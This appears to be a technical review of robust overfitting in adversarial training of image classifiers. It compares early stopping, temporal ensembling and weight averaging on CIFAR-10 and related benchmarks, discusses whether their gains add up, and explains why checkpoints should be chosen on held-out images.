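# Combining early stopping, ensembling and weight perturbation against robust overfitting: whether the gains add up, and how to test it fairly

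## Adversarial training and the late fall in robustness

Adversarial training trains image classifiers to withstand small, deliberate changes to a picture. A network trained in the ordinary way can label a photograph correctly but mislabel it after an attacker shifts the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. The attacker uses the network's gradients to work out which way to push each pixel, so the changes are not random noise. In adversarial training, the network learns from these altered pictures instead of the originals. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, call adversarial training the most effective empirical defence at present.

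Adversarial training has a well-documented defect called robust overfitting. Past a certain point in training, the network keeps getting more robust on its training images but gets less robust on new ones. Remedies include stopping early, averaging over the course of training, and perturbing the weights, and combining them all is appealing.

### The attacker's limit and the training problem

A classifier can only be robust to a stated set of changes, called the threat model, because an attacker who can change the whole image without limit can always fool it. In most work on robust overfitting, the attacker can change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, written ε = 8/255. The perturbation stays inside an ℓ∞ ball, because its ℓ∞ norm is the size of its largest entry. Some experiments instead use an ℓ2 limit, which caps the perturbation's overall length and lets the attacker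 make larger changes to a few pixels.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that nearly everyone now uses, a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a training image, $y_i$ is its label, $\delta_i$ is the perturbation, and $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$. The loss $\ell$ increases as the network gives less probability to the right label. In the inner problem, an attacker looks for the permitted perturbation that raises the loss on each image the most. The trainer then solves the outer problem by looking for weights that keep the loss small even under these perturbations.

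Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so training relies on an approximation, projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random permitted perturbation and repeats one step:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\Big(\delta + \alpha\cdot \mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{\delta}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big)$$

Each step moves every pixel value by a fixed amount α in whichever direction would increase the loss, then clips any total change larger than ε back to that limit. With α = 2/255 and ε = 8/255, a pixel that starts unperturbed and moves the same way each time reaches the limit after four steps. A fifth step would bring the total change to 10/255, and clipping returns it to 8/255. PGD-10 takes ten such steps, while the older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one.

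To test how well PGD approximates the worst-case perturbation, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images and found that the runs ended at very similar loss values. They took this as a sign that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, but conceded that PGD might miss isolated perturbations with higher loss.

After PGD perturbs a batch of images, the trainer updates the weights on them by ordinary gradient descent, then computes fresh perturbations for the next batch against the new weights. Most of the computation goes to the attack. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, estimate that training with N attack steps takes about N times as much computation as standard training.

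### Two accuracies and two checkpoints

An adversarially trained model has at least two scores. Clean accuracy is the share of untouched test images that it classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly when a named attack has perturbed them. (Many papers report error, which is 100% minus accuracy.)

Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained a network that reached 87.3% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. A measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the model's true robustness, and a stronger attack can always lower it. Adversarial training also reduced clean accuracy from the 95.2% that the same kind of network reached when trained on ordinary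 images.

Training makes many passes, called epochs, over the training set, and researchers usually save the weights along the way. The best checkpoint is the saved model with the highest robust accuracy, and the last checkpoint is the model at the end of training. In ordinary training the last checkpoint is about as good as the best one, because test performance tends to keep improving. In adversarial training, the gap in robust accuracy between the two checkpoints is the standard measure of robust overfitting.

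### How large the fall is

The reference experiment is from *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020). They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues with a Wide ResNet, a large image network, and trained it for 200 epochs. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, started at 0.1, and they divided it by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first drop, the robust test error fell to 43.2%. It then rose, averaging 51.4% over the last five epochs, while the robust error on the training images kept falling.

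Those figures correspond to robust accuracies of 56.8% and 48.6%. Over the second half of the run, the number of test images the model classified correctly under attack therefore fell by about a seventh. Clean test error meanwhile improved slightly, from 13.9% to 13.4%, and the training loss and clean accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

Rice and colleagues saw the same late fall in robustness on the other benchmarks they tried: SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-100 (like CIFAR-10 but with a hundred classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes).

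| Dataset | Limit per pixel | Best robust test error | Last robust test error | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 |

The ImageNet row needs some caution. For that dataset they continued training a model that others had released, and its error had a standard deviation of almost nine points over the last five epochs. Clean error rose too, from 37.0% to 50.5%, so the model was getting worse in general. Every row also has a small bias, because the "best" figure is the lowest of many noisy test measurements, while the "last" figure is an average.

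Still, other groups find a fall of similar size. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. Its robust accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 52.64% at the best checkpoint to 44.92% at the last. Under AutoAttack, a tougher standard set of four attacks, the same checkpoints scored 47.74% and 41.84%. The fall is 7.7 points under PGD-10 and 5.9 under AutoAttack, so the amount a remedy can recover depends on the attack used to measure it.

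Robust overfitting also depends on the size of the permitted perturbation. Dong and colleagues saw none when the limit was small, and *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports a milder effect at 2/255 than at larger limits. Rice and colleagues found that wider networks were more robust overall, but the gap between best and final robustness remained at every width they tested.

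### Changing the schedule does not remove it

Robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 starts just after the learning rate drops abruptly, but Rice and colleagues found that gentler schedules did not prevent it. They tried many small reductions over 500 epochs, a linear decline, a cosine curve, and a cyclic schedule in which the rate rises and then falls. The error curves became smoother, but the best checkpoint under each gentler schedule was less robust than the best one under the abrupt schedule. The abrupt drop therefore seems to produce the peak in robustness, and removing it lowers the peak without preventing the later decline. On SVHN, where they started from a lower learning rate of 0.01, robustness began to decline before the learning rate first dropped.

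The cyclic schedule is a partial exception, since its best checkpoint came near the end of the run. With single-step training over 50 epochs, it finished at 53.2% robust error, about level with the 53.7% reached by the best checkpoint of a 200-epoch run. But the number of epochs had to be chosen well, because the model learned too little with too few and overfit again with too many. A well-chosen short schedule therefore seems to work by ending training before robustness falls, rather than by curing the overfitting.

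*When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) tested Muon, an optimiser that orthogonalises each weight update, on the harder task of resisting several threat models at once. By epochs 10 to 15, Muon had reached about 40–44% robust accuracy, against 25–35% for ordinary stochastic gradient descent, but several of the Muon runs later overfit in the usual way.

### Catastrophic overfitting is a different failure

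Catastrophic overfitting is a different failure from robust overfitting, despite the similar name. It can occur when training uses the single-step FGSM attack, which some researchers choose because PGD takes a lot of compute. Wong and colleagues introduced the term for runs in which robust accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to 0%, even on the training images. One of their CIFAR-10 models had 85.18% clean accuracy but 0% accuracy under PGD on the test images. Starting the single step from a random point and adjusting its size raised the PGD accuracy to 46.06%.

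In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026), accuracy under PGD-10 collapsed from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. Checkpoints saved every 25 batches showed that the main drop took about 75 batches. The network still resisted the FGSM attack used in training, so the collapse was not visible in the training loop.

Rice and colleagues distinguish catastrophic overfitting from robust overfitting by where each shows up. In catastrophic overfitting, the network has adapted to a weak attack and fails against a stronger attack on the training images. In robust overfitting, the network withstands the attack on its training images but fails against the same attack on new ones, so no measurement on the training set will reveal the problem. One can also occur without the other. When Rice and colleagues reduced the FGSM step size, they avoided catastrophic overfitting,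 but robust test error still rose from 53.7% to 59.8%. When comparing remedies, a single-step run that ends near zero robust accuracy should count as catastrophic overfitting, and its score is weak evidence of how well the remedy works against robust overfitting.

### Two explanations, and no settled one

Dong and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to memorisation of hard examples. Some training images lie so close to the boundary between classes that their perturbed versions should not have fully confident labels. Late in training, the network memorises those confident labels anyway, which makes it less robust on new images.

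*Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2022) attributes robust overfitting to ever closer fitting of some easy examples, meaning those whose adversarial loss is already small. It argues that training should keep the loss on these examples from falling too low.

These give opposite advice about which images to leave alone, but the images they single out may overlap. An image that is hard at epoch 90 and memorised by epoch 150 has a small loss by then, so a method that acts on small-loss images late in training could be acting on many that were hard earlier.

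Researchers have not agreed on an explanation since. Yu, in the 2024 doctoral thesis *Exploring Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, called robust overfitting "a dominant phenomenon whose explanation remains unclear". *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* added another account in 2025, based on the features that different classes share. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, favour memorisation as the explanation, because in their runs test robustness began to fall just as the network began to fit the 10,000 hardest training images. Lee and Chung also attribute the problem to a hard subset of the training data, but they find that its size depends on the network. All their ResNet-18 models misclassified the same 5,217 training images at peak robustness, while for a much larger network the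 number was 1,559. Which images are hard therefore depends partly on the model, which makes it risky to apply an explanation from one architecture to another. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, list the wider problem of low robust error in training but high robust error in testing as a persistent challenge.

This uncertainty matters when several remedies are combined. Early stopping uses the model saved before robustness falls. Temporal ensembling, which penalises predictions that depart from a running average of the model's own past predictions, came from the memorisation account, and one form of weight perturbation came from the small-loss account. Each recovers part of the robustness that a long run loses. If they all block the same late fitting, the first one applied will provide most of the gain and the others will add little. If they act on different examples or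 in different ways, their gains should at least partly add up.

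## Early stopping, the baseline every combination must beat

Early stopping selects the checkpoint where robustness peaks and takes almost no extra compute, so another remedy is worth using only if it improves on early stopping. Several published methods beat plain adversarial training at the end of a long run but add little or nothing when both are stopped at their peaks.

### The procedure

Before training, researchers hold out some of the training images, typically 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000. After each epoch, they attack these images, usually with PGD-10, and record the share that the network still classifies correctly. They save the weights whenever that share reaches a new high, and use the last weights saved. Despite the name "early stopping", they often let the run finish and then go back to the best checkpoint, because this also shows how far robustness falls after that point.

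Attacking 1,000 images adds about 2% to the computation spent attacking the other 49,000 in an epoch. The network also has 2% fewer images to learn from.

Early stopping has to choose the checkpoint by robust accuracy, because clean accuracy does not reveal the late drop in robustness. Lee and Chung examined the test images that a ResNet-18 classified correctly under PGD-20 at its best checkpoint but misclassified under the same attack at its last. Without the attack, the last checkpoint still classified more than 95% of these images correctly. For a model that has to resist several threat models at once, *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* recommends choosing the checkpoint by its accuracy against all of them together rather than against one.

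The attack used for selection also has to be strong enough. In the single-step runs that Pan studied, accuracy under three steps of PGD rose to 86% while accuracy under ten steps collapsed, so selecting by the three-step score would have kept a model that failed against the stronger attack. Selecting with ten steps is safer but can still fail. One of Pan's collapsed runs kept a high PGD-10 score on the held-out images while its test robustness disappeared. Both failures come from catastrophic overfitting, so they are less of a worry when training uses PGD-10.

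A thousand held-out images are usually enough to choose a checkpoint. A robust accuracy near 50% measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.6 points, but much of that error cancels when comparing checkpoints on the same images, and the drop that early stopping has to detect is usually several points. Rice and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a pre-activation ResNet-18. The checkpoint chosen on 1,000 held-out images had 46.9% robust error on the test set, compared with 46.7% for the best checkpoint chosen using the test set itself.

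### Plain training catches up with TRADES

TRADES was a leading method when Rice and colleagues ran their experiments. It trains on the ordinary loss for clean images plus a penalty on any difference between the network's predictions for an image and for its perturbed version. Its inventors reported 43.4% robust error on CIFAR-10, which researchers considered a substantial improvement over plain adversarial training.

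Rice and colleagues ran the public TRADES code to completion and found 44.1% robust error at the best checkpoint and 50.6% at the end. With the same Wide ResNet and 20-step attack, the best checkpoint of a plain adversarial training run had 42.3% robust error. Under their own, slightly stronger version of PGD, plain training had 43.2% error and TRADES had 45.0%.

Part of the reported advantage of TRADES came from early stopping. The paper describes 100 epochs of training, with the learning rate falling at epochs 75 and 90, but the released code trains for only 76, one epoch past the first fall. In the reproduction, epoch 76 was the best of all 100. Plain training matched TRADES when it was also stopped early.

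Later measurements on smaller networks mostly support this, although TRADES keeps some of its lead on CIFAR-10. Wu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, report AutoAttack results for a ResNet-18 at the best and last checkpoints. On CIFAR-10, TRADES led plain training by 5.0 points at the last checkpoint and by 1.3 at the best. On CIFAR-100, it led by 4.1 points at the last checkpoint but trailed by 0.2 at the best. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification*, also found that the two methods were level on CIFAR-100 at the best checkpoint and that TRADES was 1.7 points ahead on CIFAR-10.

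### Regularisers compared with early stopping

Rice and colleagues also tried the usual remedies for overfitting in ordinary training:

- ℓ1 and ℓ2 regularisation add a penalty on the size of the weights, measured by their absolute values or their squares.
- Cutout blanks out a random square of each training image.
- Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels.
- Semi-supervised training adds unlabelled images, which an ordinary classifier labels first.

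For the first four, they tried a range of strengths and reported the best setting. The errors below are for CIFAR-10 with the pre-activation ResNet-18.

| Method | Robust error, last | Robust error, best | Difference (points) | Clean error at best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 46.9% | 46.7% | 0.2 | 18.2% |
| ℓ1 regularisation | 53.0% | 48.6% | 4.4 | 15.4% |
| ℓ2 regularisation | 55.2% | 46.4% | 8.8 | 14.9% |
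| Cutout | 48.8% | 46.7% | 2.1 | 16.4% |
| Mixup | 49.1% | 46.3% | 2.8 | 19.0% |
| Semi-supervised data | 47.1% | 40.2% | 6.9 | 17.2% |

In the early-stopping row, "last" means the checkpoint chosen on held-out images. The best ℓ2 error is 46.4% in both the paper's main table and its appendix. The main table gives the ℓ2 difference as 55.2, which is evidently the final error copied into the wrong column. Subtracting the best error from it gives 8.8. The appendix also gives the difference as 8.8, but it lists the final error as 51.4%, which would make the difference 5.0.

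None of the four regularisers matched early stopping when training ran to the end. Weak settings didn't prevent overfitting, and strong ones kept the network from becoming very robust. Adding early stopping to them helped little. Mixup reached 46.3% robust error and ℓ2 46.4%, against 46.7% for early stopping alone, while cutout equalled it and ℓ1 did worse. Cutout and the weight penalties had lower clean error at their best checkpoints, which may be a real benefit, but the paper reports no repeated runs to show how stable these differences are.

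The gains from cutout and early stopping clearly do not add up. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparable run without any remedy, in which a plain ResNet-18 trained on a schedule of the same length ended at 54.8% robust error. Relative to that run, cutout alone lowers the error by about 6 percentage points and early stopping alone by about 8. If these gains added up, the combination would reach about 41% error, but it reached 46.7%, the same as early stopping alone. The individual gains are approximate because the comparison uses results from two papers, but the shortfall is far larger than any likely mismatch between the papers.

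Semi-supervised data was the exception. Rice and colleagues filled half of each training batch with images from an extra set of 500,000, which doubled the computation per epoch. They saw no severe robust overfitting, but robust test error swung over a range of almost 10 points from one epoch to the next, even late in training, and averaged 47.1% over the last five epochs. Early stopping had a different role here, which was to select a good epoch from an unstable run. Combining it with the extra data brought robust test error to 40.2%, 6.5 points lower than early stopping alone. Because this gain came with far more data and computation per epoch, it is weak evidence that a remedy using only the original images could match it.

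### Reading the best and last columns

When a paper reports each method at its best and last checkpoints, the "best" column already includes early stopping, because selecting the most robust checkpoint is a form of early stopping. A method's best figure therefore measures the method combined with early stopping, whether or not the paper presents it that way.

The difference between a method's best figure and plain training's best figure is what the method adds to early stopping. The difference between their last figures is the method's effect without early stopping. The difference between a method's own best and last figures is what early stopping adds to it.

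The table below applies this to three methods, all tested on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. SR-WDRO, by Liu, Wang and colleagues, gives more weight to examples with high adversarial loss. Wu and colleagues replace each label with a mixture of the true label and the predictions of an averaged copy of the network. Liu, Yang and colleagues blend the network's weights after each epoch with those from the previous epoch, and add a penalty that aligns the outputs for clean and perturbed images. Gains are in points of robust accuracy over the last checkpoint of plain training.

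| Source | Attack | Plain training, last | Gain from stopping alone | Gain from method alone | Gain from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | PGD-10 | 45.16% | 7.75 | 3.42 | 6.79 |
| Wu and colleagues | AutoAttack | 43.19% | 5.62 | 3.99 | 7.19 |
| Liu, Yang and colleagues | AutoAttack | 41.36% | 4.97 | 6.61 | 7.44 |

In all three cases, early stopping and the other method together gain much less than the sum of their separate gains. The label mixture adds 1.6 points to early stopping, and the weight blending adds 2.5. SR-WDRO lowers the result by about one point, as its best checkpoint scores 51.95%, against 52.91% for plain training. With a Wide ResNet, it scores 1.8 points below plain training.

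Liu, Wang and colleagues emphasise that their method, SR-WDRO, has the smallest gap between the best and last checkpoints, at 3.4 points against 7.75 for plain training. The gap alone is a poor measure of success, because a method can shrink it by raising the final accuracy or by lowering the peak accuracy, and SR-WDRO does some of both. It mainly helps someone who cannot stop early and has to use the last checkpoint.

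BETA, a training method described in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), shows a similar pattern. It changes the objective that the attacker maximises, and its best and last checkpoints perform about equally well. It clearly beats the usual methods at the last checkpoint but is only comparable to them at the best checkpoint. BETA therefore looks like a substitute for early stopping that would add little to it.

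### Choosing the checkpoint on test images

Many "best" figures come from attacking the test images after every epoch and reporting the highest score. This leaks information, because the test images should play no part in building the model. The highest of 200 noisy measurements is partly luck, so the same model would probably score slightly lower on new images.

With 10,000 test images and a single run, selecting a checkpoint on the test set has a small effect on its score. If two checkpoints near the peak give different results on 10% of the images, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 0.3 points from chance alone. This is consistent with the 0.2-point difference that Rice and colleagues found between selecting on test images and on held-out ones. Part of that difference may come from using only 1,000 held-out images, which can miss the true peak. They concluded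 that selecting on the test set did not appear to overfit to it significantly, but still urged researchers to use validation sets.

The leak can be larger when a researcher has more options to choose from. If ten training configurations were equally robust and chance varied each score independently with a standard deviation of a third of a point, the highest score would on average be about half a point above its true value. Rice and colleagues tried thirteen versions of their learning-rate schedule and lowered the best robust test error from 46.7% to 46.0%. They measured each version by its lowest test error, so some of that improvement may be due to chance.

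Selecting the best checkpoint on the test set inflates its score more when the training curve is noisy. Checkpoints from an unstable run disagree on more images, so their errors are more independent and the highest score owes more to chance. This tends to inflate the results of methods that train erratically more than those of averaging methods that smooth the curve.

How much this matters depends on the size of the claimed gain. A leak of 0.2 points is negligible next to the 6.5-point gain from semi-supervised data, but it is half of mixup's 0.4-point gain over early stopping, even before allowing for random variation between runs. Adding a third remedy to two others is also likely to produce only a small gain, so a comparison of combinations needs held-out images more than most experiments do.

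### What early stopping gives up

Li, Yu and colleagues point out in *Soften to Defend* that the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy is often not the one with the best clean accuracy. A model saved soon after the first drop in the learning rate misses any gains in clean accuracy from later training.

On CIFAR-10, early stopping usually lowers clean accuracy only slightly. In the plain runs of Liu, Yang and colleagues, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 5.0 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points. The loss of clean accuracy can be larger on harder datasets. In the plain runs of Wu and colleagues on TinyImageNet-200, which has 200 classes, early stopping raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 3.5 points. Someone who expects few attacks might reasonably prefer the last checkpoint in that case.

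Early stopping sometimes lowers clean error as well as robust error. When Rice and colleagues trained with TRADES against an ℓ2 attacker, clean error rose from 15.7% at the best checkpoint to 33.9% at the end of training.

A method that maintains robustness through the whole run can achieve higher clean accuracy than early stopping, even if its robust accuracy is no higher. On TinyImageNet-200, the last checkpoint of Wu and colleagues' method had 18.8% accuracy under AutoAttack and 47.7% clean accuracy, compared with 18.1% and 45.9% for plain training stopped at its peak. On CIFAR-10, the last checkpoint of their method was 2.6 points better on clean images but 1.6 points worse under attack. A comparison should therefore report both clean and robust accuracy for each configuration, measured at the same checkpoint.

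### Selection rules in recent papers

Papers from 2025 and 2026 do not all choose a checkpoint by the same rule. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, apply one rule to more than twenty training methods. They hold out 1,000 images for each CIFAR dataset and 2,000 for Tiny-ImageNet, then keep the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on those images. Pan follows the same protocol. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) also selects by robust accuracy on a validation set, without using the metrics it is testing. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) attacks a validation set with PGD after every epoch to decide when to stop, and runs AutoAttack only on the final models.

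Other papers still select the checkpoint on test data or leave unclear which data they used. Liu, Wang and colleagues define "best" as the highest robust test accuracy during training. Liu, Yang and colleagues choose the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under PGD-20, and describe splitting CIFAR-10 into 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, with no validation set. Their "best" figures can still be used to compare methods within each paper, since every method had the same advantage, but differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

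A baseline can be weak even when its checkpoint is chosen properly. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, plain PGD training on CIFAR-10 scored 44.3% under AutoAttack, although they chose the checkpoint on held-out images. With the same type of network, Wu and colleagues' plain training reached 48.8% at its best checkpoint and 43.2% at its last. The most likely reason for the gap is the learning-rate schedule. Pan and Yao raise and then lower the learning rate smoothly over 100 epochs, and schedules of this kind reached a lower peak robust accuracy in Rice and colleagues' tests. Early stopping can only pick from the checkpoints that training produces, so a method that beats a 44.3% baseline by three or four points may still be no better than plain training with a better schedule, stopped at its peak.

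## Ensembling over training time: averaging predictions or weights

An ensemble combines several models so that their errors partly cancel. Papers on robust overfitting use the word for three procedures that require very different amounts of computation. Temporal ensembling averages one network's past predictions on the training images. Weight averaging averages one network's past weights and uses the result as the final model. A conventional ensemble trains several networks separately and averages their predictions on each new image.

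| Procedure | Extra cost in training | Networks to run per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal ensembling | A stored prediction for every training image and one more forward pass per image per epoch | 1 |
| Weight averaging | A second copy of the weights and one final pass over the data | 1 |
| Ensemble of k separate networks | k training runs instead of one | k |

The first two add little memory or compute. For CIFAR-10, the stored predictions are half a million numbers, about 2 MB. The extra forward pass increases the compute for PGD-10 training by roughly 3%, since training already sends each image forwards and backwards through the network eleven times. *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues, 2018) puts the extra memory for weight averaging at around 10%.

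A conventional ensemble takes far more compute, but it improves robustness. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, averaged the predictions of two separately trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and reached 55.69% robust accuracy, against 54.44% for one network. They tested with AutoAttack and another attack aimed at specific wrong classes. The 54.44% matches their result for a single network with weight averaging. Without weight averaging, a single network reached 53.66%, so the second network added 1.3 to 2.0 points, depending on the baseline.

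### One-hot labels and hard images

Temporal ensembling came into adversarial training through Dong and colleagues' work on memorisation, which attributes robust overfitting to overconfident labels for hard images. Training normally uses one-hot labels, which give the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. If a photograph of a cat already looks a little like a dog, a sensible prediction under attack would split the probability between the two classes, but training on the one-hot label still rewards full confidence in "cat". The network can only reach that confidence by memorising the image.

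Networks have the capacity to do this. When Dong and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 images completely random labels, a Wide ResNet trained with TRADES fitted nearly all of the perturbed images. Plain adversarial training failed to converge on the same labels, apparently because its gradients were too unstable.

They offer two pieces of evidence that overconfident labels cause robust overfitting. One is that robust overfitting does not occur when the perturbation limit is small. At such limits, an attack rarely brings an image near a class boundary, so a confident label remains appropriate.

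The other is that the same images are hard for different networks. Dong and colleagues trained two networks from different random seeds and ranked the training images by adversarial loss. The two rankings had a Kendall's rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 means identical orderings and 0 means unrelated ones. They would therefore put a randomly chosen pair of images in the same order about 92% of the time. Between a Wide ResNet and a ResNet-18, the correlation was 0.78, or about 89% agreement.

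The correlation is good evidence that some images are hard for most networks, but it does not show that their labels cause the overfitting. The result for small limits also has another explanation. In *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) attribute robust overfitting to non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the class but that an attacker can alter within the limit. They argue that the drop in the learning rate lets the network memorise these features in the training images, which the attacker can then exploit on new images. A weak attacker introduces few such features, so this account also predicts little overfitting at small limits.

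Wang and colleagues also found that robust overfitting was worst at a limit of about 10/255 and became milder with stronger attacks. If larger perturbations only made one-hot labels less appropriate, overfitting should have kept getting worse. The memorisation account could explain the decline if networks cannot memorise images under very strong attacks. Dong and colleagues found that training accuracy fell well short of 100% at 32/255, but in Wang and colleagues' results overfitting began to decline far below that limit. The label argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is not decisive.

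### How temporal ensembling limits confidence

Laine and Aila (2016), in *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning*, developed the method for datasets with only a few labelled images. It also tolerated wrong labels. Randomising half the labels in SVHN barely reduced its accuracy, and with 80% randomised it still classified more than 90% of images correctly. Dong and colleagues adopted it because they regard one-hot labels on hard perturbed images as a kind of label noise.

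After each epoch, the trainer updates a running average $p_i$ for each training image $x_i$:

$$p_i \leftarrow \eta\, p_i + (1-\eta)\, f_\theta(x_i)$$

Here $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the network's current vector of class probabilities for the unperturbed image. With η = 0.9, the newest prediction gets a tenth of the weight, and the latest seven epochs together get about half. The average starts at zero, so its entries sum to less than 1 at first. The trainer therefore rescales it to a probability vector, $\hat p_i$.

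The training problem then gains a second term:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\Big\{\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),y_i\big) + w\,\big\|f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i)-\hat p_i\big\|_2^2\Big\}$$

The new term is the squared distance between the prediction for the perturbed image and the running average, multiplied by a weight w. Dong and colleagues raised w gradually to 30 along a Gaussian curve. Laine and Aila had found a slow increase essential, because otherwise the network could get stuck without learning to classify anything. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (Hameed and Buesser, 2022) used the same method and switched the term on at epoch 90, ten epochs before the first drop in the learning rate.

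A three-class example shows the effect. Suppose an image's true class is cat, the running average is (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) for cat, dog and frog, and the current prediction for the clean image is (0.60, 0.30, 0.10). The updated average is

$$0.9\times(0.50,\,0.40,\,0.10)+0.1\times(0.60,\,0.30,\,0.10)=(0.51,\,0.39,\,0.10).$$

The table compares two possible predictions for the perturbed image, with the penalty at its full weight of 30.

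| Prediction for the perturbed image | Ordinary loss | Squared distance from average | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure: (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) | 0.80 | 0.0072 | 0.22 | 1.01 |
| Memorised: (0.95, 0.04, 0.01) | 0.05 | 0.3242 | 9.73 | 9.78 |

The memorised prediction has a much lower loss than the unsure one until the penalty is added. Its total loss is then nearly ten times as high as the unsure one's, and the total is lowest when the network gives cat a probability of about 0.53. The penalty therefore lets the network go only slightly above its average confidence.

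For an easy image with an average of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the penalty for the same confident prediction would be only 0.05. The method therefore acts mainly on images the network has been unsure about, without anyone having to identify them in advance.

The average also follows the network with a lag of roughly ten epochs, so confidence can still rise gradually over a long run. If the network is already confident when the penalty starts, the average is confident too and the penalty does little. Hameed and Buesser explain the method's failure in their SVHN runs this way.

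### What temporal ensembling gains

Both groups tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The figures are accuracies under AutoAttack.

| Experiment | Plain, best | Plain, final | Temporal ensembling, best | Temporal ensembling, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, main result | 47.74% | 41.84% | 50.59% | 49.62% |
| Dong and colleagues, mean of three runs | 47.85% | 41.62% | 50.37% | 49.36% |
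| Hameed and Buesser, mean of five runs | 48.04% | 42.64% | 49.99% | 48.95% |

Temporal ensembling adds 6 to 8 points at the end of training and 2 to 3 points at the best checkpoint. The smaller gain is still many times the standard deviation between runs, which was about 0.2 points at the best checkpoint. Both groups picked that checkpoint on test images, but a bias of a few tenths of a point from doing so could not explain the gain. Hameed and Buesser used a penalty weight of 300 instead of 30, which may be why their gain was a little smaller.

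Averaged over three runs, the method reduces clean accuracy from 83.8% to 82.4% at the best checkpoint and from 84.9% to 82.7% at the end of training. It also leaves more overfitting in a larger network. With a Wide ResNet, accuracy under PGD-10 still fell from 59.30% at the best checkpoint to 56.63% at the end.

Dong and colleagues also compared temporal ensembling with other ways of softening or discarding labels. Label smoothing, which moves a fixed share of every label's probability to the other classes, reached 49.02% at its best checkpoint but only 44.39% at the end, so treating all images alike recovers much less than softening the targets image by image. The corresponding figures were 49.60% and 48.49% for co-teaching, in which two networks filter out suspect images for each other, and 50.21% and 49.73% for self-adaptive training, an earlier method that also softens the training labels.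 Temporal ensembling had the highest best-checkpoint score of these methods, but self-adaptive training matched it at the end.

Over three runs, temporal ensembling raised the best AutoAttack accuracy of TRADES by only about half a point, from 48.86% to 49.40%, compared with 2.5 points for plain training. A likely reason is that the two penalties overlap, since TRADES already ties the perturbed prediction to the current clean one, and temporal ensembling ties it to an average of past clean ones.

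### Averaging the weights

Ordinary weight averaging keeps an average $\bar\theta$ of the weights θ for testing, without changing how the optimiser updates θ. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) distinguishes this from methods in which the average feeds back into training.

Stochastic weight averaging, which Izmailov and colleagues introduced for ordinary training, gives every saved network equal weight. They train normally for most of the planned epochs, then hold the learning rate constant or cycle it so that the weights keep moving. At the end of each epoch or cycle, they add the current weights to an average of the n networks collected so far:

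$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \frac{n\,\bar\theta+\theta}{n+1}$$

The exponential variant updates the average after every training step and gradually forgets old weights:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \tau\,\bar\theta+(1-\tau)\,\theta$$

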